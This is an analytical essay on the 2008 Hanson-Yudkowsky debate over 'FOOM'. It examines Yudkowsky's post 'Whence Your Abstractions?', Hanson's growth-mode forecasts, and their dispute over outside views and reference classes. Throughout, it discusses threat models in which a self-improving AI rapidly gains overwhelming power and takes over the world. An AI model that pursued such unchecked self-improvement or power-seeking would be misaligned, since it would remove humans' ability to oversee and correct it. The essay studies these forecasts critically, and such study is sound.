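# Yudkowsky's "Whence Your Abstractions?" and Hanson's replies

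## What Hanson and Yudkowsky believed before the post

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the safety of artificial intelligence, published the short post "Whence Your Abstractions?" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 20 November 2008. He wrote it during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson over FOOM, also called hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself and rises very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability. Hanson forecast the effects of machine intelligence from a class of earlier events that included the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In the post, Yudkowsky asked what justified Hanson in putting self-improving AI in that class. Both men had helped launch the blog in 2006 under Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (*Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases*, 2006). Hanson had trained in physics and spent nine years as a computer researcher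 before he taught economics at George Mason University. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later reprinted the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, replacing many uses of the word "singularity" with other terms.

### Hanson's growth modes

In Hanson's work, a growth mode is a long period in which the economy or the population doubles at a roughly steady rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of these modes to 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything humans produce, going back two million years. Most of that period's estimates are based on population figures, assuming that people lived near subsistence and new abilities mostly led to population growth. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose staff have worked on the same data, credits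 him as the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. For reference, he added an earlier mode in which the maximum size of animal brains doubled about every 34 million years.

Ten years later, Hanson presented the series to a wider public, first in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and then on the blog. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) listed four known transitions, which he called "singularities", and predicted that after the next one the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

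| Growth mode | Approximate start | Doubling time, IEEE Spectrum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | not given | 34 million years |
| Humans (hunting) | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The projection assumes that the next transition will speed up growth by about as much as the earlier ones did, so the next doubling time is the present one divided by a past speedup. By the magazine's figures, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. Dividing the present doubling time of fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The three-month figure is longer than the "week to a month" that Hanson gave a few paragraphs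 later.

The faster forecast uses the 6.3 years in the last column, which the magazine did not print. This is the estimated doubling time once industry has fully arrived, and it depends on how Hanson modelled the changeover between modes. He combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/a), where the power *a* sets how abruptly the new one takes over. At *a* = 1 the two add up. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. The best fit gave 2.4 for the coming of farming and 0.094 for the coming of industry. On those numbers the industrial transition was still under way, with its midpoint in 2020, and the observed doubling time of 15 years reflected an economy part way between two modes. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speedups in this model, which run from about 140 to 250, gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Dividing it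 by the magazine's 60 and 250 gives a range of nine days to five and a half weeks, close to what Hanson printed.

His paper also contains a second model, a plain sum of the modes. To fit the data, it needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he could not naturally interpret. That extra mode makes two of the past speedups small, so the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks (0.05 years) to four years. In June 1998, Hanson (1998) had given a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. The two models have the same number of free parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the plain sum and 1.7% for the one he preferred. When he refitted both on data up to 1900 only, the plain sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.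 The actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model had put the industrial transition forty years too late, though it got nearly the same doubling time. The record therefore gives little reason to favor a forecast of two weeks over one of four years, or the reverse. Most of the difference depends on whether one counts the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as a separate growth mode or as the middle of a slow transition.

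Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting doublings. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming displaced it, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy had already doubled ten times, which made a change look overdue. Brains had doubled 16 times, and if the industrial economy lasted for as many doublings, the change would come around 2075. He was tentative about all of this. The magazine's text had him "expect" a discontinuity more dramatic than the earlier ones, but he complained on the blog that this was too bold and that his last draft had said only that one "may follow".

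Hanson's curve-fitting rested on a view of where growth comes from. Endogenous growth theory is a family of economic models in which technical progress results from activity inside the economy, such as research or practice. In these models, more output pays for more of the inputs that raise output. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that growth can accelerate when those inputs bring increasing returns. Hanson emphasised practice. He wrote in the magazine that most gains are small and come from the people who build and use things, and that even a spectacular gain in one part of a complex system improves the whole only a little because the system has so many parts. An innovation would therefore have to affect nearly everything to change the growth rate of the whole world. His candidate was a machine substitute for human labour, which earns about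 two thirds of income in rich countries. He thought the most likely way to achieve this was emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software.

Hanson therefore took fast change seriously, even an economy that doubles every two weeks. But he doubted that one project could keep such growth to itself, an issue the debate came to call locality. In his June post he argued that each new mode of growth had given its early adopters a smaller advantage than the last. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, so a head start lasts for fewer of them. People can copy a discovery, whereas genes could spread only by displacing other genes. Trading partners also grow together, so Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe even though it began the industrial revolution. Hence he expected moderate inequality from the next transition and "nothing like a basement AI taking over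 the world". This part of his case rests on a trend across three or four events and depends very little on the doubling times. Some of his readers immediately objected that an AI's owner, unlike a farmer, can hide the new technology by keeping its code on a private server.

### Yudkowsky's optimization processes

On 23 June 2008, three days after Hanson's post, Yudkowsky answered with "Optimization and the Singularity", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint under a different title. He covers the same history but focuses on a different quantity, optimization power. He uses "optimization process" to mean anything that finds rare, well-fitted designs in a large space of possibilities, such as natural selection or a human mind. A car's parts reassembled at random would almost certainly not make a working vehicle, and the power of an optimization process is its ability to produce arrangements that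 chance almost never would. Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson was looking at "populations and resource utilization", while he himself was looking at the production of improbable patterns.

Yudkowsky then separates two levels. The object level contains the things that a search produces, such as cats, dams and steam engines, and the meta level is whatever does the searching. A cat is vastly more complicated than the procedure of mutation, recombination and reproduction that made it. Yudkowsky calls the meta level of an optimization process "protected" when the results of the search do not change it, as has been the case through nearly all of history. Genes do not usually redesign natural selection, and people invent sciences with brains that have the same parts as those of the first farmers. The few exceptions were small compared with the complexity of a cat or a brain, but they marked the epochs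 of history. Cells and sexual recombination changed how evolution searches, and writing and science slightly changed how people think.

An AI that understood and could rewrite its own source code would remove that protection. The machine code would stay fixed at first, and later only the laws of physics would, but neither does the searching. Anything that made the AI better at designing things would also make it better at designing itself. If the AI is too weak to find such improvements, nothing happens, just as nothing would happen if someone told a chimpanzee to rewrite its brain. If it is strong enough, each improvement it finds helps it search for more, and past growth curves can't show how fast this would go because the searcher stayed fixed in all of them.

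An obvious objection is that each further step of self-improvement might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on the human line and had not needed exponentially more time for each increment of improvement. This is some evidence about how hard it is to find better brains, but it is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the improvements came from evolution and no brain designed its successor. He conceded that the whole argument was "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

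Yudkowsky's sharpest complaint about the growth series was that it ignored causes. If the next big innovation were a set of drugs, each worth five IQ points, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years. But it might instead be an AI that rewrites itself at electronic speeds. He thought a predicted doubling time of one month was far too slow for the AI and far too fast for the drugs. Hanson replied the same day, in a post that also tested the optimization picture against the historical record. He said he had meant his estimate to be unconditional. It was a guess made without knowing which innovation would come next, and he did not claim that the rate would be the same for all of them. This resolves the contradiction, but an unconditional estimate does little to answer Yudkowsky's question, which was what happens if the next innovation is a self-improving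 AI.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson reopened the subject on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Some sets of tools can be used to improve one another, and UberTool claims to have found an exceptionally good set. It plans to improve the tools in private, use the improved versions to improve them again, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

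The next day Hanson offered the nearest real case he knew to UberTool. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He saw early and in detail what such tools would look like, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. But his team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the world, or even become radically productive at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. He argued that tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AI minds or a single one would be any more plausible.

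Yudkowsky replied in comments, asking what distinguished Engelbart from the two cases in which he thought a takeover had succeeded. He ruled out farming and industry as examples. He added "recursivity" to Hanson's list of factors that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or a change in its own structure. He wrote that recursivity and cumulative advantage, which builds up from earlier wins, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term "recursivity", and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

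Engelbart's failure cannot settle much between them, because it is what both of their views would lead us to expect. The mouse did not change its users' brains, so on Yudkowsky's account the meta level stayed protected and no runaway should have followed. In Hanson's argument, only the claim about small insights carries over to AI. If a better AI design also takes thousands of small discoveries, a single project that can rewrite itself still has to make all of them.

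### Two ways to forecast something new

Hanson and Yudkowsky also differed on how to forecast such an event. Hanson took the method in his June post from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo. They distinguished an inside view, in which people forecast a case from its own plan and obstacles, from an outside view, in which they forecast it from the results of a class of similar past cases. People favour inside views and are usually too optimistic when they use them. Hanson warned readers to expect excuses for why the next transition was exceptional.

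Yudkowsky accepted the research on the outside view but disputed how widely it applies. In *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a dialogue in which Plato argues that death must give rise to life as sleep gives rise to waking, and dismisses every objection as special pleading. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again. Yudkowsky argued that once two people have picked different classes of comparison, neither can persuade the other by repeating that the outside view is the better method. He thought the outside view did work for predicting when a textbook will be finished, because the same causes delay nearly all textbooks.

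In *The Weak Inside View*, published in November, Yudkowsky (2008) turned this into a rule with three cases. Where engineers understand every part precisely, they can calculate a result nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. He called this the strong inside view. For work that people have done many times under similar causes, the outside view works better. For an event without close precedent, where the causes have changed, he thought that both methods fail and only a weak inside view remains, in which people reason about causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions only where the support strongly favors one side.

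Yudkowsky illustrated this point with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the computing power a given sum buys. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But human engineers produced that trend by thinking at human speed. If minds that run a million times faster take over the engineering, extending the trend assumes that a pattern will continue after its cause has changed. Yudkowsky would not say how fast progress would then be, but he thought it should speed up and said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down.

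A commenter called Russell objected that chip designers already relied more on computers with each generation just to keep the doubling time constant, because the easy improvements had been made. Yudkowsky replied that, with a constant doubling time, chips would become about a hundred times faster in ten calendar years, even though minds running a million times faster than ours would have had ten million years to think about them. He found this absurd but admitted that he did not know how to take the disagreement further. Russell's mechanism was real, and rising difficulty could cancel a good part of the gain from faster thought, but it would have to cancel nearly all of a millionfold speedup to keep the doubling time constant.

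### The odds each man gave

Under the same post, Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson had by then defended the pattern for ten years, but he put the chance that it would not continue at between one quarter and one half, so its failure would be "only one or two bits of surprise." (An event with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability one quarter carries two.)

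Later on 18 November, Hanson listed what he thought they agreed on. Machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over whether emulations or hand-coded programs would come first. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave this a probability of less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

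Hanson's two figures imply more confidence that a lone AI would not FOOM than that the growth series would hold. If a FOOM would count as a break in the series, his numbers leave at most a 2 to 4% chance that a lone AI would be the cause if the series broke. That confidence can't come from his growth curve, which he gave a substantial chance of failing, so it must come from his reasons for expecting new abilities to leak, spread and depend on trade. Hanson said something similar in a 2010 comment on Yudkowsky's *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, protesting that his case had always consisted of much more than a projection from the last three jumps. In November 2008 he described that larger case as a matter of abstractions, descriptions that keep some features of a thing and drop the rest. He took his abstractions from economists who study growth, and he said that Yudkowsky had worked out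 his own and had yet to prove them on a range of other events.

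## The post of 20 November 2008 and Hanson's first replies

### Hanson's hammer

On 19 November 2008 Hanson defended his way of reasoning in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*. Since June, Yudkowsky had been contrasting "surface analogies" with reasoning about deep causes. His example of a surface analogy was the hope that a neural network would think because it resembled a brain. Hanson disliked this contrast because he thought the real choice was between abstractions. He used a hammer as an example.

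A person can calculate a blow's energy using only the hammer's length, the mass of its head and the percentage of energy that goes into recoil. Whether the hammer is comfortable to hold depends on the handle's radius, its friction and how well it absorbs shock. The hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry in a tool kit. It is dangerous to hold up in a lightning storm because it is long and conducts electricity. Predicting who will be holding it requires knowing who owns it and whom they know.

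Hanson argued that none of these descriptions is deeper than the others. A hammer and a mask may have similar texture and colors, which matters to someone choosing wall art but doesn't help in working out how hard the hammer is to carry. So people should judge an abstraction by how useful it is for their purpose. For understanding how machine minds will be created, Hanson recommended the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, he wrote, humans, farming and industry were "relevantly similar".

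Usefulness is a sensible test, but the hammer example makes it look easier to apply than it is. Everyone knows that mass matters when carrying a hammer and that conductivity matters in a storm, because people have carried many objects and physicists understand lightning. In 2008 nobody knew comparably well which features of an economy, if any, are relevant to how fast a self-improving AI would improve.

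Yudkowsky answered in the comments by citing the origin of life, which he had described in his own post that day. There he supposed that the first replicator had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself. The copying alone raised the chance of encountering that pattern to 10⁻²⁰. Copying errors mattered far more, because a few of them produced better replicators, which began a search for better designs. Hanson said he disagreed with nothing important in this history, though he thought life had probably started before the Earth formed.

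Yudkowsky and Hanson differed over how anyone could have predicted the dawn of life. Yudkowsky argued that no earlier event, taken whole, was similar enough to reveal its properties, but that an observer could have done better by looking at the parts. Atoms would go on behaving like atoms, and some patterns already led to others, as stars lead to planets. Once a pattern led back to itself, forming a cycle, the observer could infer that something new would follow. Yudkowsky called this causal modeling and thought it could work for something unprecedented if it consisted of familiar parts in a new arrangement. Whether self-improving AI could be predicted from the rise of humans, farming and industry was, he wrote, "precisely the issue at hand". He would compare such an AI only to the dawn of life, and only in the size of the event.

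Hanson asked whether he had "completely failed to communicate". He said that Yudkowsky had not explained what he meant by causal modeling and was again offering a choice between that and analogy, even though the hammer list contained many kinds of reasoning that were neither. Hanson added that he had so far thought of the earlier "singularities" as sudden growth speedups, but was open to other ways of thinking about them. Yudkowsky challenged his description of them as growth speedups in a post the next day.

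### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, wrote that he had never felt he was getting through to Hanson either. He found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI so "flabbergasting" that he wanted to step back and look for the source of their different intuitions. The post is informal, but it contains an argument with seven steps:

1. An abstraction is a boundary around possible things, events or patterns, and whoever uses it expects the things inside to behave alike. No abstraction is neutral.
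2. Hanson applied the word "singularity" to human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Anyone who accepts that usage has very nearly accepted his thesis, because the word already puts AI among the events from which he forecasts.
3. People draw boundaries by relying on earlier ones. To pick out humans as things that wear clothes, speak and have a certain shape, one must already be able to pick out clothing and language. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if drawing the right boundaries took up 80% of a real AI's computing. It is therefore always worth asking where an abstraction came from.
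4. A boundary drawn from similarities differs from one drawn from causes. Someone who has watched other people die of hemlock can predict that Socrates will die of it too. Someone who has never seen a poisoning, but knows how organic molecules behave, can predict that coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between Socrates's nerves and muscles.
5. Hanson's examples assess the hammer directly. To judge the cost of carrying it, a person pictures putting it into the tool kit. Anyone who does this sees that shape matters too, although Hanson listed only volume and mass: a thin ten-foot pin has little volume and is a great nuisance. None of the examples reaches a new conclusion about the hammer by grouping it with other things, so they are poor support for a forecast that groups AI with farming.
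6. To choose that group, Hanson must already have reasoned about causes. His forecast therefore rests on an inside view, and a loose one of the kind that Yudkowsky had described in *The Weak Inside View*, even if he takes an outside view afterwards.
7. People who picture the causes differently will draw different groups. The two men should therefore compare their pictures of the causes, and Hanson should not simply say that he expects "this Singularity to resemble past Singularities".

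Yudkowsky ends the post by asking Hanson whether "things that do sudden growth speedups" is really the root of his abstraction, and whether he really wants to "go with" that. The commenter derekz admired the exchange but found this ending needlessly belligerent. The second step is harder to follow in the 2013 book, because its editors changed "singularities" to "transitions" in Hanson's post but left the word in Yudkowsky's complaint. Readers of the book therefore see Yudkowsky object to a word that no longer appears in Hanson's post.

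The fifth step is too strong, as Yudkowsky's own lightning storm example shows. He says that we already have a boundary around conductive things that one should not hold up high, and that we only check whether the hammer falls inside it. But this is a forecast by grouping. People learn something from it about a hammer that nobody has ever held up in a storm, and it works because the physics behind the group is sound. He needs the weaker claim that such a forecast is only as good as the reasons for the group, which is close to his sixth step.

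Another commenter, Aron, thought the Socrates example unfair because it gives one method the words of a five-year-old and the other the words of a college graduate, so the second is bound to look better. He added that the real question was how much one thinks one knows about the underlying mechanics. This is a good objection, and it applies to more than the example's tone. If hemlock has killed everyone known to have drunk it, the simple forecast about Socrates is at least as reliable as the chemist's. The chemist has the advantage only if nobody has drunk the poison before and the chemistry is right. Even with excellent chemists, drug companies have to test a new drug on people before selling it, because the body often reacts in ways the chemistry did not suggest. A self-improving AI, like an untested poison, has no track record, which favors Yudkowsky. But his argument also needs something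 like a chemist's knowledge of the AI's parts, and in 2008 he had nothing close to that.

### Why disagreement was "not allowed"

Near the start of the post, Yudkowsky remarks that he and Hanson both know that "disagreement is not allowed". He is alluding to a theorem about people who reason by probability. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability after seeing the evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

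The proof starts with the set of possibilities that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. The first person's evidence divides this set into groups, and she cannot tell apart the possibilities within a group. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number, *p*, in every group, so the average over the whole set is also *p*. By the same reasoning, the second person's average over the set is his posterior, *q*. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability within that set, so *p* equals *q*.

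Common knowledge requires more than each person knowing the other's opinion. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Ann and Bob each assess the probability that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is above 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the number is 1, Ann's probability is one half and Bob's is one third. Ann can work out Bob's because she knows the number is not 4, and Bob can work out Ann's because it is one half whatever the number is. They know each other's probabilities and still disagree. But Bob's probability is not common knowledge, because he can't rule out 3, and if the number were 3, Ann would not know whether Bob had seen a 4.

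Hanson took the theorem as seriously as Yudkowsky did. He and another economist, Tyler Cowen, wrote a paper called "Are Disagreements Honest?". In a passage that Econlib quotes, they explain that another person's opinion is a summary of everything that person knows, powerful enough to remove any disagreement that comes from different information. They acknowledge in the same passage that Aumann's result required many strong assumptions.

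The debate did not meet those assumptions. Hanson was only guessing that Yudkowsky put the probability of a sudden takeover above 10%, so the two posteriors were not common knowledge. The men probably did not share a prior either, since a person's prior includes some view of which past cases a new one is likely to resemble, which is what they were arguing about. The theorem therefore did not imply that they should agree. Yudkowsky's use of it is still defensible, because he concluded only that when two people have tried for months to exchange their reasons, they will probably have settled whatever was easy to put into words, and what is left will be hard to state. This was his reason for asking where Hanson's categories came from instead of asking about AI itself.

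### Hanson's two comments

Hanson replied twice beneath the post. In his first comment, he wrote that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always make sense of new things with abstractions collected from old ones. He rejected the contrast between using an abstraction and assessing a thing directly, arguing that we are always trying to assess a thing's own characteristics, even when we use an analogy, and that our best abstractions are how we do it. He had already said that his abstractions came from the economic literature on growth and were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events".

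In his second comment, Hanson took the distinctive feature of Yudkowsky's scenario to be a sudden speedup in growth, caused by an expanded channel of feedback. In this scenario, the overall capability of a whole, mostly autonomous system grows, and the system's capacity depends mainly on its "knowledge" in a broad sense. Hanson wrote that economists have many useful abstractions for such a case, and that thousands of researchers had vetted them over decades by trying to understand other systems "like" this one, "at least in terms of these abstractions".

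The second comment is the better answer because it shows that Hanson did not need a loaded word to connect AI with economic growth. Yudkowsky's own account of FOOM has the same form. Around the same time, beneath a post in which Hanson tried to summarize his argument, Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow as an illustration. If a laborer pushes the wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of its position is a straight line (d*x*/d*t* = *c*). If its speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve (d*x*/d*t* = *kx*). The second equation also describes an economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output at a constant return. An economist would recognize it and ask what determines *k* and whether it stays constant as *x* rises.

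Hanson asked nearly that question. He observed that Yudkowsky's case seemed to depend on the difference between object-level and meta-level innovations, with only meta-level ones raising the growth rate. Economists also pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how the two distinctions compared. Hanson could therefore say where his abstractions came from. He drew on a body of causal theory about how knowledge and output reinforce each other, so Yudkowsky's contrast between noticing similarities and reasoning about causes separates the two men less neatly than the Socrates example suggests.

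### The step that Hanson left standing

Hanson did not answer the sixth step, the claim that one needs causal reasons before grouping AI with farming and industry. He gave reasons for thinking that growth economics is relevant to feedback in general, but he did not explain why feedback inside a program that rewrites itself should behave like feedback inside an economy, where people learn slowly and buy most of what they need from others. He came close to conceding the point when he wrote "at least in terms of these abstractions." With that qualification, he claimed only that the systems economists have studied are like a self-improving AI when both are described in economists' terms. Yudkowsky had asked whether those terms capture what matters about the AI.

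Neither comment named any of the vetted abstractions or explained what they implied. A reader called r.s. told both men to put away the hammers and Socrates and describe the tools they were really using, and complained that Hanson's "dense block of text" was too hard to get through. Hanson was somewhat more specific in a later conversation. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), he considered growth theory imperfect but the best conceptual tool available for explaining large-scale change. Economic models sometimes contain parameters that could in theory drive each other up very fast, but this rarely happens in practice. He thought this was why people who know computer science well find a hard takeoff plausible, while people who know economics well do not.

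That experience is some reason to distrust a feedback loop that works in theory. But "rarely" is again a frequency within a group of cases. If the earlier loops fizzled out because human researchers were scarce, or because people take decades to train, their failure is weak evidence about a loop that needs neither human researchers nor decades of training. The economist must know why the earlier loops failed before applying the record to this one.

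A group made up of sudden growth speedups has a further problem. Hanson chose its members by their result, so it leaves out every new channel of feedback that did not change the long-run growth rate, and it cannot show how often a new channel does change it. At best it can suggest how large the next speedup will be if there is one, though this assumes that something common to the earlier speedups set their size. Hanson had offered three causes in *Outside View of Singularity*, but they were meant to explain a different pattern, the shrinking advantage of first movers. An AI project that kept its discoveries secret and needed few trading partners would escape two of them.

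The sixth step shows that Hanson needed to argue for his choice of group, but not that the group was wrong or that a forecast from causes would have been more accurate. Every outside view needs some judgment about causes. Someone who predicts a textbook's completion date from other textbooks has judged that the color of the cover doesn't matter, and Yudkowsky accepted that forecast. Outside views are useful because choosing a reasonable group usually takes much less knowledge than working out a result from its causes.

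When nobody supplies that argument, the result is what Yudkowsky later called "reference class tennis" in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*. Another writer on the same site had classed belief in a technological singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson's reference class, growth transitions, led to a very different forecast.

### Whether the demand applies to Yudkowsky

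A commenter called Ian C. replied to Yudkowsky's post that Hanson's "singularity" might be very broad, but so was "optimization process". That term covers natural selection, a human engineer and an AI, which have about as little in common as brains and factories. A broad category is still useful for a forecast if its members share the cause on which the forecast depends. "Mass", for example, applies to planets and hammers and predicts the behavior of both. By this standard, Yudkowsky's complaint about grouping "such massively different things" is no better than Ian C.'s.

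The cause Yudkowsky had in mind was whether the products of a search improve the thing that does the searching. This is a more specific claim than that growth curves look alike, and it explains why he refused to treat farming as a precedent. But such improvement can vary in degree. In a later discussion thread on the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Whence Your Abstractions?*, one reader compared Engelbart's mouse to an AI that can change one line of its source code per week and must try each change to see whether it helps, and farming to an AI that had made one of its key algorithms more efficient. The reader offered these only as a way of playing with ideas and could not see why Yudkowsky reacted so strongly to such comparisons. They are easy to make in Yudkowsky's own terms, and they turn his sharp line between old cases and new ones into a question of how much feedback there is and how strong it is.

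In his comment about the wheelbarrow, Yudkowsky proposed taking any reasonable set of curves that fit the history of optimization so far and fitting the same curves to an AI that puts much of its output into improving its own search. He wrote that the result is either flat or FOOM, depending on whether the AI is below or above a certain threshold. Those curves come from evolution and human science, so to apply them to an AI, he had to assume that natural selection, scientists and programs belong in one group when predicting how hard improvements are to find. Yudkowsky was therefore extending a pattern past a change in its causes, which was his own objection to Hanson's forecast.

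He did suggest looking for evidence in why EURISKO, an early-1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb, had stopped improving, or in why a compiler that speeds up other programs does not keep getting faster when one runs it repeatedly on its own code. In both cases software works on itself, which is closer to a self-improving AI than farming is. That the improvement stopped in both fits his idea of a threshold below which self-improvement levels off, but it would fit equally well if there were no threshold and such loops always died out. He admitted that he had written the comment in a rush and that it might not make sense.

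## The dispute over testing, to December 2008

### Hanson's test on the historical record

Yudkowsky's account of optimization covers the past as well as the future, and Hanson had tried to check it five months before "Whence Your Abstractions?". In *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, his reply of 23 June 2008, Hanson turned the account into a ranking of what makes capability grow faster. New kinds of optimization process, such as natural selection, brains with culture or a full AI, ranked highest. Improvements to how such a process searches, which in Yudkowsky's telling included cells, sex, writing and science, ranked second. Ordinary inventions that make other inventions possible ranked lowest. If the ranking is right, growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture began.

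Hanson compared this with five dramatic events in the fossil record:

| Event | Billion years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells in threads) | 3.5 |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 |
| Metazoans (animals) | 0.6 |

Perhaps two of the five, cells and sex, were improvements to the search. None was a new kind of optimization process, and the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable in the record than any of them. Hanson admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a strong test, and put more weight on recent history. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry sped up growth by similar factors, whereas the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have had a far larger effect than the other two. He also doubted the causes Yudkowsky seemed to favor. Few early farmers could write,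 and what people wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

Hanson's comparison of sizes is weaker than it looks. For farming and industry, he compared the growth of human output before and after each transition. For the arrival of humans, he divided the doubling time of the largest animal brains by the doubling time of the human population, which gives a speedup of about 150 times. Brain size and population are different quantities, so this figure can't show whether the arrival of humans was an unusually large jump. *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, a later discussion thread, summarizes Hanson's post by saying that the theory's predictions "seem to be false", which is more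 than his evidence supports.

Yudkowsky commented that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and said farming had not even crossed his mind as a major innovation. When he fitted it into his account, he put writing last. People learned to sow seeds, farming fed a hundred times as many of them, tax collectors took the surplus, cities grew, and people in cities invented writing. Hanson then asked what the theory was for, and why anyone should worry that a change to the meta level would cause a speedup in the future if such changes had not caused the speedups of the past.

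### Wolves and growth rates

Yudkowsky answered on 21 November, the day after "Whence Your Abstractions?". In *Observing Optimization*, he objected to using population and output to measure how well a search is going. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it will displace the old kind, but a fixed supply of rabbits will support about 9% fewer wolves. The population falls even though natural selection has found a better design. Similarly, people may invent deadlier weapons without producing any more food.

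Yudkowsky would rather have measured how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, but this is hard to infer from fossils. He expected sex to have sped up evolution, but could not say whether it should have led to more species or fewer, because it also keeps a population's genes mixed together. He called Hanson's series of growth modes "a pure phenomenology", a record of growth without its causes, and so one that could not contradict a causal account of the search behind that growth.

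In a second post that day, *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky explained that the speed of a search depends on how many good designs lie close to the present one, how many resources go into searching, and how efficiently the searcher uses them. He guessed that evolution's speed rises with the logarithm of population size, up to a maximum. A population of a million would then evolve only twice as fast as one of a thousand. He also rejected the label "meta-level determinism". He said that an ordinary innovation could have an enormous effect by opening up new designs, and that changes to the search itself are rare because evolution cannot favor a trait for benefits that arrive a thousand generations later. Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depends on much more than whether it is "meta".

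This made the theory more plausible but much harder to test. Yudkowsky had trouble saying which innovations counted as changes to the meta level. He called it a matter of taste whether cells did, and when he came to DNA he joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". Hanson commented that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to history, he needed other data to connect them to.

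Yudkowsky replied that it depended on how heavily he relied on them. Predicting a doubling time requires a close fit to data. He wanted to ask only whether the curves would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth, slow takeoff, which he considered an easy question. But the range is narrow only if improvements do not get much harder to find as an AI gets better, and he had no measurements of that.

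### Test near, apply far

Hanson stated his own standard on 3 December in *Test Near, Apply Far*. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to test the markets on topics that produce many forecasts in a short time and that other methods have also forecast, so the results can be compared. Similarly, he wrote, someone who explains the great voids in space by a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby. He argued that new theories are "way too easy" to generate, so people who want to understand something far from their experience should rely on concepts that have worked well on familiar things.

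Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say what evidence an observer at that time would have had, and that some observers might not have had enough "to do a decent job". This is a large concession, because Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would be an event of that kind. But it does not refute Hanson's rule, because an observer with no tested concepts would still have had no reason to trust an untested one.

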